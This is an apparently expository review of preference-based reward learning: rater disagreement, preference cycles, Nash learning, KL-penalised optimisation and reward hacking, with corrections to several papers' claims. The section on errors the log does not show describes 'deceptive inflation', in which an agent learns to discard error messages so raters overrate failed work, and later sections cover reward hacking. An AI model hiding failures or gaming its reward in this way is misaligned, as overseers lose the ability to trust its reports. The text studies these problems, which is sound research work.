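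Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether correlations help predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On synthetic data in which only the correlations carried information, a model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time and one trained on pairs was right 50%. The gains on real data were modest. The three-way model was right 68% of the time on sushi rankings, compared with 66% for a standard model without correlations, and the two were about equal on film ratings. The number of three-way choices the method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. This makes the method impractical for individual responses, which are almost all different, unless features allow them to share data.

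### A separate reward for each person

A developer can avoid pooling raters by learning whose preferences each label expresses. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) builds rewards for individual users from reward features that all users share. In the simplest form of this idea, user u has the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

where everyone's comparisons help to train the features ψ, and only the short list of weights w_u is personal. In the 60/40 example, the system would give B to the people who gain 1 from it and A to everyone else. Compared with giving everyone A, average utility would rise by 0.6 instead of falling by 3.4.

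Learning a separate reward for each user requires a record of who supplied each label and several comparisons from every user, including new users. The earlier limits on coverage then apply to each person separately. Separate rewards also don't determine which output to choose when many people have to share one, such as a public notice.

When everyone receives the same output, the developer may only need to know what kinds of raters exist and how common each kind is. Halpern and colleagues report that a developer can't learn this from one comparison per rater, but can learn the whole distribution of rater types from two, under some conditions on the structure of preferences. The developer can then choose openly how to weigh the types. One option is to maximize the product of people's utilities, which favours a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the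 rest, although both average 2.

### Errors that the log does not show

In all of these cases, raters have information that the reward model isn't given. The opposite can also happen, such as when a software agent runs hundreds of commands but shows its user a short log, so the person who rates its work doesn't know everything it did.

Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees an observation o, such as the log, and forms a belief about what really happened. The rater then estimates the return G, which is the total reward of the events behind the log, and chooses according to

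$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid o]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid o']\big)\Big)$$

where the averages run over the rater's beliefs and β measures how consistently the rater picks the option that looks better. Standard training treats these choices as judgments about the events themselves. It therefore learns how good each outcome looks to the rater.

In the main example, an agent can try to install graphics software normally, in which case any error appears in the log. It can also try with a setting that discards error messages, or skip the installation. A failed attempt with error messages discarded leaves the same empty log as no attempt.

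Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5, a failure −5 and no attempt 0, and discarding errors subtracts 1 because it makes later repairs harder. Raters who see a success message assume that the agent used normal logging. Raters who see an empty log think there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure, so they value it at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as raters see it |
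|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 0 | 0 |
| Installs with errors discarded | −1 | 2.2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

A policy trained on these labels learns to discard errors, the worst of the three options. Raters would have to be at least 83% sure that there was a failure when the log is empty before the learned reward stopped favoring this. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of their own version, the policy switched exactly where the theory predicted.

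Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy makes raters overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and gets a better rating as a result. Suspicious raters can cause a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and raters doubt that silence means success. The policy then learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting on last week's results, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if each outcome always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't must show at least one of these problems when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

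### What a correct model of the rater leaves open

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues prove that even then, unlimited comparisons determine the return only up to

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where c is a constant and G′ is any change in the returns that raters' beliefs average out to zero for every observation. (G′ must also be a return that rewards on individual states could produce.) They call the set of such changes the ambiguity. When raters see everything, each observation has one explanation, so G′ can only be zero and the result reduces to the earlier one for full observation.

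The ambiguity is large in the installation example. Suppose raters believe that 90% of success messages come from normal installations and 10% from installations with discarded errors. Subtracting 1 from the return of a normal success and adding 9 to the return of a success with discarded errors changes the average by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, so raters would give exactly the same labels. The same is true of subtracting 100 and adding 900. The labels are compatible with a reward that strongly favours discarding errors, and a reward model that fits them perfectly might learn that reward.

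In the long-log example, however, the ambiguity disappears. Lang and colleagues tested four small simulated settings, two from each example. Standard training never found the best policy, but a method that was given the raters' beliefs found it in three settings. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the labels did not determine which policy was best.

Nobody has a complete description of what real raters believe. If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the return. If there is ambiguity, the labels need to carry more information, for example by having some raters inspect the full record at greater cost. In the installation example, a rater who could see which commands the agent ran would value the two kinds of success separately, which would remove the ambiguity between them.

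### Raters who don't look closely

Raters can also miss facts that are in front of them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* writes the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + a\,\Delta^*$$

where Δ* is the reward gap that the rater would settle on after careful study. The number a, which is never negative, measures the attention the rater gives to the comparison. The default η is a pull towards one response regardless of its merits, perhaps because it comes first or looks familiar.

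If a pair splits evenly, the two responses may be equally good. Or one may be better by 3, but raters overlooked the difference (a = 0). Or raters may have noticed some of it (a = 0.5), but a default of −1.5 towards the longer response cancelled the effect. All three explanations give the same 50% win rate. The paper proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the comparison data exactly. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind therefore can't help distinguish the explanations.

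Uneven attention can make the reward model wrong even when there are no defaults and the majority is right about every pair. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. C's flaws are obvious next to B, so B beats C 88% of the time. A's strengths are hard to notice, so A beats B and C only 60% of the time each. A's Borda count is 60%, but B's easy win over C raises its count to 64%, the average of 40% and 88%. The fitted reward of B is therefore about 0.12 higher than that of A.

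Low attention also makes labels much less informative. When the signal is weak, the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with 1/a², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. Giving raters more time, or tools that highlight the relevant differences, could be cheaper than buying more labels.

Response times might supply some of the missing information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. How strongly people's choices depended on this gap varied sixfold between participants. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about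 the size of the gap, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, so it is unclear how well this would carry over. A quick choice between two long answers might mean that one is obviously better, or that the rater didn't read them.

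## Why finer features can expose contradictory preferences

Giving the reward model finer features, which distinguish more responses, could fix many of these errors. Finer features can separate a right dose from a wrong one, but they can also separate responses for which the raters' combined preferences contradict each other. Dong and colleagues argue that features can therefore be too fine as well as too coarse. They base this on an exact split of the excess loss into two parts. The split is correct and useful, but it doesn't imply that an intermediate feature size is best.

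### Splitting the excess loss

Write D(p‖q) for the excess loss on a single pair when the true win probability is p and the prediction is q. The excess loss of a reward model is the average of D(p̄‖σ(Δr)) over pairs, where p̄ is the pooled win probability. Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs with the same features. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

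The proof inserts p̃ between the two probabilities. D has one term for each label a rater can give. For a single pair, the first term is

$$\bar p\log\frac{\bar p}{\sigma(\Delta r)} = \bar p\log\frac{\bar p}{\tilde p} + \bar p\log\frac{\tilde p}{\sigma(\Delta r)}$$

and the same step works for the term with 1 − p̄. Now average over all pairs that share the same features. Both p̃ and σ(Δr) are constant across these pairs, so only p̄ varies in the last term, and its average is p̃. That leaves D(p̃‖σ(Δr)).

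Embedding loss comes from distinctions the features discard, and no score head can reduce it. Agreement cost is the remaining gap between the averaged win probabilities and those the scores imply. In the medicine example, with an even mix of right and wrong doses, a head could match the 55% average exactly, so all 0.28 of the excess loss was embedding loss. If every response has its own features, p̃ equals p̄ and the embedding loss is zero.

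### Cycles that no scores can fit

Suppose a third of raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; another third as B, C, A; and the rest as C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

To match these win probabilities, a reward model would need A to score log 2 above B, B to score log 2 above C, and C to score log 2 above A. Reward differences around a loop always add up to zero, but here the log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08. Dong and colleagues call this total the cycle sum:

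$$C = \log\frac{\tilde p_{AB}}{1-\tilde p_{AB}} + \log\frac{\tilde p_{BC}}{1-\tilde p_{BC}} + \log\frac{\tilde p_{CA}}{1-\tilde p_{CA}}$$

If the cycle sum isn't zero, no scores fit all three pairs exactly. This can happen without a Condorcet cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, the majorities are consistent but the cycle sum is 1.10. Uniform label flips also produce nonzero cycle sums.

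In the example with three groups of raters, the best scores are all equal. Raising one response's score improves the prediction for the response it beats and worsens the prediction for the response that beats it. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Averaged over pairs drawn at random, a third of which match a response with itself, the excess loss is 0.038. Coarser features give the same total:

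| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| B from the other two | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| All three responses | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

In the middle row, A and C share a feature cell, so they get the same score. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so together they beat B half the time, which the reward model matches exactly by giving B that same score. Finer features that separate A from C expose the cycle, but the model predicts no worse than before.

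Separating embedding loss from agreement cost still helps a developer decide what to do. Better features can reduce embedding loss, but finer features can't reduce agreement cost unless they add information about the rater. In this example, a model given each rater's group could fit three consistent rankings.

### A lower bound on the loss

Dong and colleagues also prove that cycles force a minimum agreement cost. For each pair, take the error in log-odds, which is the log-odds of p̃ minus the reward difference. Around a loop the reward differences cancel, so the three errors add up to the cycle sum C, and their squares must add up to at least C²/3. A log-odds error of a costs at least κa²/2, where κ = p̃(1 − p̃), provided the model's prediction is no more extreme than p̃. Averaging over random triples gives

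$$\text{agreement cost} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa_{\min}\,C^2\big]$$

where κ_min is the smallest κ among the three pairs. The paper says that this weight reduces the influence of cycles with a nearly even pair, but the formula does the opposite. At an even split κ is 0.25, and at 99% it is 0.01, so cycles that contain a lopsided pair count for less.

The main theorem combines this with a bound on the embedding loss:

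$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; 2e + \frac{\ell_\delta^2}{2}\,\bar P_\delta, \qquad e=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar p-\tilde p)^2\big], \qquad \ell_\delta = \log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

The quantity e is the average squared error from replacing each win probability with its average over the feature cells. The factor of 2 comes from Pinsker's inequality, D(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)². P̄_δ is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 50% + δ, with each cycle weighted by κ_min. The number ℓ_δ is the log-odds of a win probability of 50% + δ.

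In the three-response cycle, each majority of two thirds just qualifies when δ is 1/6. If the features distinguish all three responses, e is zero and the lower bound is 0.012. If A and C share a cell, the averaged probabilities contain no cycle, and the lower bound is 0.037. The true best loss is 0.038 in both cases. The lower bound falls by two thirds with the finer features although the loss stays the same, so it is a poor guide to which features are better. For the finer features, an upper bound in the paper's appendix is much tighter, at 0.040.

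The appendix extends the result to DPO, with features at every token position, but gives the constant as 8 instead of 2. The larger constant doesn't follow from Pinsker's inequality, and the three-response cycle is a counterexample. In that cycle, when all responses have the same features and the policy is identical to the reference, the excess loss is 0.038, but a constant of 8 would require at least 0.148.

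To connect the bound to feature size, Dong and colleagues show that coarse features can hide a cycle only by increasing e. Substituting this into the theorem gives a bound of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; c - (\beta-2)\,e, \qquad \beta = \frac{3\,\ell_\delta^2}{2\,\delta^2}$$

where c depends on the cycles in the raters' preferences. Because ℓ_δ is at least 4δ, β is at least 24. This bound rises steadily as finer features reduce e, so it has no minimum at an intermediate size. Using the fact that agreement cost can't be negative would give a bound that first falls and then rises as features get finer. But it would still be only a lower bound, and the actual loss need not follow the same curve.

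Another version assumes that raters value similar texts similarly, so merging them loses little. If similarity means few edits, the medicine example counts against this assumption, because changing 5 ml to 50 ml adds one character but makes the dose ten times larger.

### Can finer features make the best fit worse?

Dong and colleagues assume that any two responses with identical fine features also have identical coarse features. Under this assumption, any reward function that can be expressed with the coarse features can also be expressed with the fine ones, because the head can assign the same reward to responses that only the fine features distinguish. So with an unrestricted head and unlimited data, switching to the fine features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss. Agreement cost can rise, but by no more than embedding loss falls.

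The theorems don't contradict this, because they cover only a restricted set of rewards. For each pair, the predicted win probability must be no further from 50% than p̃ is. If p̃ is 70%, the prediction must lie between 30% and 70%, and if p̃ is 50%, the two rewards must be equal. The paper calls this condition mild and notes that any reward matching the averaged probabilities meets it, but no reward matches them when the cycle sum isn't zero.

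The restriction also depends on the features, so it can allow a reward under coarse features but rule it out under finer ones. Suppose raters split evenly between responses F and G and between G and H, but 90% of them prefer F to H.

| What the features distinguish | Best total, any reward | Best total, restricted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| H from the other two | 0.045 | 0.045 |
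| All three responses | 0.033 | 0.082 |

With the finest features, the best unrestricted scores drop by 0.58 from F to G and again from G to H. They wrongly predict that F beats G 64% of the time, but this error improves the overall fit by bringing the prediction for F over H closer to the 90% preference. The restriction forces F to equal G and G to equal H, so the model has to predict an even split between F and H as well. The restricted column has its minimum at an intermediate feature size only because of this restriction, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't have.

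### What the experiments measured

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic data and three real datasets. The synthetic raters belong to several types. Each type's utilities combine a common ranking, a component that produces cycles when the types are pooled, and noise. Each item has a random binary code, and its features are the first d digits of that code, so longer prefixes always refine shorter ones.

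Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi their rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench human judgments of chatbot dialogues. The researchers used pretrained sentence encoders to turn each joke, sushi type or response into a vector, then grouped the items by these features and fitted one score per group. The paper doesn't explain how they formed the groups, but they must have used some rounding or clustering, because two different texts would almost never have exactly the same coordinates.

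As dimension increased, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, as the theory predicts. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, although for MT-Bench the paper says only that it may be. This minimum needs another explanation, because the best total shouldn't rise with dimension when the groups are nested.

The restricted set of rewards is probably not the reason, since the description of the fitting procedure mentions only gradient descent on one free score per group. Limited data is not a good explanation either. The real-data results use the full dataset both to fit the scores and to measure the loss, and the argument about nested features applies to win rates in a finite dataset as well as in a population. A small dataset can inflate the agreement cost with accidental cycles, but it can't make the best fit to that same dataset worse.

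Incomplete fitting is more plausible. If all scores start at zero, the total loss starts the same for every feature size. With more groups, each group appears in a smaller share of the pairs, so its score may move more slowly, and a fixed number of steps would leave the finest features furthest from their best fit. Clusters also need not be nested, since a division into ten can cut across a division into five. Or the fit may have counted every pair of groups equally while the reported loss counted every pair of items equally. A simple check is to start the fine fit from the coarse scores. The total loss would then start at its coarse value, and a higher final loss would show that the fitting had gone wrong.

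The DPO curves are easier to explain because the policy stayed fixed and the researchers averaged its implicit rewards within each group instead of refitting them. Finer groups therefore expose errors already in those rewards. If a policy's implicit rewards differ by 4 on a pair that raters split 60 to 40, the excess loss on that pair is 0.95, compared with 0.02 if the two responses share a group. If the loss were lowest at a coarse grouping, that would show that averaging hides the policy's badly scaled rewards, rather than reveal anything about the features.

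Finer features can make a model worse at predicting comparisons it hasn't seen. By a standard approximation, estimating k free scores from n comparisons adds about k/(2n) to the expected loss on new ones. With 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 separate cell scores add about 0.05 and 100 add about 0.005, so the finer division is better only if it lowers the best possible loss by more than 0.045. In the three-response cycle, separate scores don't lower the best possible loss, and with 100 comparisons they add about 0.01 to the expected loss. This tradeoff makes an intermediate level of detail best, but that level becomes finer as the data grow, and it would exist even if raters never disagreed.

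### How often preferences form cycles

In theory, cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many responses. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the response a majority prefers gets the higher reward, which is a much weaker condition than a Bradley-Terry fit. They prove that if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle, and they show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

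With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings give a cycle. With more responses, the probability that a cycle exists somewhere approaches 1 exponentially fast, for any number of raters from three upwards. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about growing numbers of annotators, but it concerns growing numbers of responses.)

If three raters each rank the responses at random, any given three responses form a cycle with probability 12/216, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, and the chance that at least one is cyclic is 44%. For 300 responses, it is 99.7%. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to raters who tend to favour some responses, provided that the ratio between the strongest and the weakest response stays below a fixed limit.

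A perfect reward is therefore unlikely, but the best available one may still be good. One cycle among 300 responses hardly affects the average loss. The amount of agreement lost depends on how common cycles are and how large their majorities are. Cycles should be rare, and their majorities small, when some answers are clearly better than others.

The available measurements mostly concern machines. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) used two Llama 3 models as judges on UltraFeedback and varied the order of the responses to reduce position bias. The judgments were intransitive in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that such cycles arise because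 a model draws on several consistent orderings, and pooling its repeated answers mixes them. If so, a single language model can behave like a group of raters who disagree.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds at least one Condorcet cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The "voters" are measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. The search covered every combination of three of the six measures and every trio of models, so finding at least one cycle in most subjects isn't surprising.

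Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study that found cycles in real data on people's preferences, but none of these sources gives a rate for human judgments of language-model responses. Such a rate would be hard to measure because labels can form cycles by chance. Suppose win probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with A beating B 75% of the time, B beating C 75% and A beating C 90%. If each pair gets one label from a different rater, the three labels form a cycle 11% of the time. Estimating the true rate requires many labels for each pair, which preference datasets rarely have.

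The only feature used for Chatbot Arena is, in effect, the language model's name, and a feature that coarse can hide cycles among individual answers. The very small excess loss there therefore doesn't rule out contradictory preferences.

### Replacing scores with pairwise predictions

A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which one wins without scoring each response separately, so it can represent cycles. If it receives the same features as a reward model, its best prediction for a pair is p̃, and its excess loss is the embedding loss. In the three-response cycle, finer features reduce that loss from 0.038 to zero but don't reduce the reward model's loss. With enough data, a developer could train both kinds of model on the same features and estimate the agreement cost from the difference in their losses.

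A policy can't simply maximize a preference model, because in a cycle every response loses to another. The method of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* instead treats training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the response that raters prefer:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The solution is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Halpern and colleagues note that, for a single prompt and without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, this is a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which chooses at random with carefully set probabilities.

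Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 80%. The Nash policy produces A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Every response wins exactly half the time against this mixture, so no opponent has an advantage. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives B and C equal scores and A a lower one, since B and C each win 55% of their comparisons on average. The Nash policy still produces A twice as often as C, because A usually beats B, the most common response in the mixture.

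Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, when there are no ties, the policy mixes exactly when no response beats all the others. They also prove that a response that beats all the others becomes rare under their random-ranking models as the number of responses grows. But this protection is limited. With two responses and a 60/40 split, the policy always gives the majority's choice. In an example from the paper, three responses form a cycle, but the policy produces only a fourth, which beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. Even when the policy mixes, the probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities, not on how many people like each response best.

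Near-copies can also change the outcome abruptly. Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can, however close they are. If A beats B 50.1% of the time, the policy always produces A. If we then add a slightly improved version of B that beats both by the same margin, the policy never produces A. In practice, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy would soften this jump.

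The strongest argument for Nash learning is a worst-case guarantee about average utility. Suppose every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with utility differences multiplied by a consistency factor η. For large η, the best policy's average utility is at most about η/2 times that of the Nash policy. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller ratio. For a policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward, the ratio can reach about η, and the known upper bound grows with η². With η = 20, a rater picks a response that is better by 0.1 about 88% of the time, and the leading terms of the worst-case ratios are 10 for Nash learning and at least 20 for reward maximization. Even a ratio of 10 is a weak guarantee, and we can infer little from it about typical cases.

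Pairwise prediction also takes more computation. Ranking 64 responses with a reward model takes 64 scores, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 predictions. Training avoids comparing every pair by letting the policy play against its own outputs. However, developers also lose the single score for each response that they could use to filter or select responses.

A preference model can also reproduce cycles that come from poor judgment. Tripathi and colleagues had a model rewrite responses that language-model judges had rejected, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The judges reversed their preference about 35% of the time when they compared the two responses directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each one separately. Among responses that followed their formatting instructions perfectly, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases,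 while direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%. These judges were general language models following a prompt, so a preference model trained on human labels may behave differently. But if small differences in style decide many of its comparisons, some of the cycles it learns will reflect those differences, and a Nash policy will be computed as if those cycles were real disagreements about quality.

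## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned reward

Most developers keep the single score despite its contradictions, and train a policy to write responses that score highly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the usual objective, which is the policy's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

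Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximises this objective is π*, the one behind DPO. It is proportional to the starting policy times e raised to the power r/β, and the constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why it is the best, put DPO's expression for the reward, β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

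$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which means π = π*.

Dividing the probability of one response under π* by that of another removes Z(x):

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

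If the two responses are in the same feature cell, their rewards are equal and the last factor is 1. Training then leaves their relative probability unchanged, however weak the penalty is. For example, it cannot favour a response with the right drug dose over one with the wrong dose if the two share the same features.

Suppose the starting policy gives the right dose 40% of the time, gives the wrong dose 10% of the time and otherwise declines. If the comparisons come from this policy, 80% of the answers that give a dose are right, and their shared reward is 1.15 higher than the reward for declining.

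| Policy | Right dose | Wrong dose | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Shared features, β = 0.5 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared features, β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Separate features, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 0.02% | 1.5% |

With shared features, training doubles the number of wrong doses, because it makes every answer with a dose more likely. Training doesn't change the average quality within each cell, so the trained policy can be no better on average than the best cell was before training. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses has the same limit if ties are broken at random.

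A real policy rarely reaches this optimum. Because the policy is a neural network, a training step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, so the ratio of right to wrong doses can drift. But the reward does not favour the right dose, and the penalty pulls the ratio back towards its starting value.

Optimisation can turn a near-tie in reward, unlike an exact tie, into a large change in the odds between two answers. In the RM-Bench question about Schrödinger's cat, the right answer scored 0.01 above its one-word variant, and the longer wrong answer scored 0.18 above the right one. At β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the right answer over its variant by only 1.1, but it would multiply the odds of the longer wrong answer over the right one by 6.

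### When an omitted attribute competes with a rewarded one

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion: optimising a reward that omits some attributes drives those attributes to their minimum. In their model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but raising any attribute uses up limited resources. A robot optimises a proxy that increases with some attributes and ignores the rest. If the robot settles on a final state, every ignored attribute must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an ignored attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

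Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources to these two, the total rises to 20, when all four numbers are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach 0.

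The loss can be arbitrarily large if an ignored attribute can fall far enough and if, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition fails if two attributes trade one for one and people value them equally, because moving all the resources to one of them then leaves people no worse off.

The two results rest on different assumptions about the omitted attribute. Changing 5 ml to 50 ml frees no resources and leaves the reward unchanged. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for more of a rewarded one, which moves the robot to a different feature cell with a higher reward. Their robot also incurs no penalty for moving away from its starting point, and it eventually maximises the proxy.

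A single formula covers both cases for KL-penalised policies. Let v be any attribute of a response, whether or not the reward model can detect it. Differentiating π* with respect to 1/β gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(v,\,r)$$

As the penalty weakens, the average of v falls if responses with higher v tend to have lower rewards, and stays the same if v and the reward are uncorrelated.

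Suppose every response has ten sentences, each of which either adds detail or warns of a side effect. The starting policy chooses between the two with equal probability, and the reward model gives 0.5 for each sentence of detail and 0 for each warning. The starting policy writes five warnings on average, while the best policy writes 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. If responses were not limited to ten sentences and the number of warnings were independent of the amount of detail, the average would stay at five for every β.

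Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold the omitted attributes constant, if it can, so that a suitable proxy rises only when people are better off. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement until all four numbers reach 5, at which point people should stop the system. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react.

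### Cleaning three rooms

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is hackable, meaning that it ranks some policy above another that has a higher true reward.

A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because whenever it ranks one plan above another, the gap is at least 1. The omitted kitchen can offset at most 1, so the higher-ranked plan is at worst tied in true reward. Skalse and colleagues say informally that omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included.

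This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time. The proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom scores the first policy higher, 1 to 0.9, but its true reward is lower, 1 to 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where all random policies are allowed, if neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

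Language models choose their words at random, so by this standard almost every reward model is hackable. But the definition requires only that the reward model ranks one pair of policies wrongly, and training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Maximising the attic-and-bedroom proxy, for example, gives a robot no reason to neglect the kitchen unless the robot is short of time. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict.

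### Rare responses with huge scores

The KL penalty protects against some errors in the reward better than others. Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as true value plus an error. Either one has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under, say, a normal distribution. If the two are independent, neither has heavy tails, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

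If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a high average reward while staying close to the policy it started from. Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's responses has an erroneous score of 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.08, even if its other responses are no better. Capping the reward prevents such large gains from rare errors.

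Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly, and found a string that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama 7B-chat was very unlikely to write this string, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama 7B-chat but an average reward only about 0.02 higher. The independence assumption is more doubtful. It can fail when increasing a rewarded feature reduces an omitted one, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice.

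### Robots with accurate rewards and bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed how far a policy can fall short when its reward model predicts preferences well. In three simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a target with the tip of its arm, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which supplied the preference labels for pairs of movements. The movements came from a policy trained on the true reward, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. Pairing up 324 movements gave 52,326 comparisons. A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a new policy trained on that reward for a million steps.

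| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Poor optimisation does not explain the failures. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, even though the latter was much more successful at the task. In the reaching task, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

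The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin, because fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and sometimes past it. Its reward depended on the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance between them. The two match when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in nearly all recorded movements.

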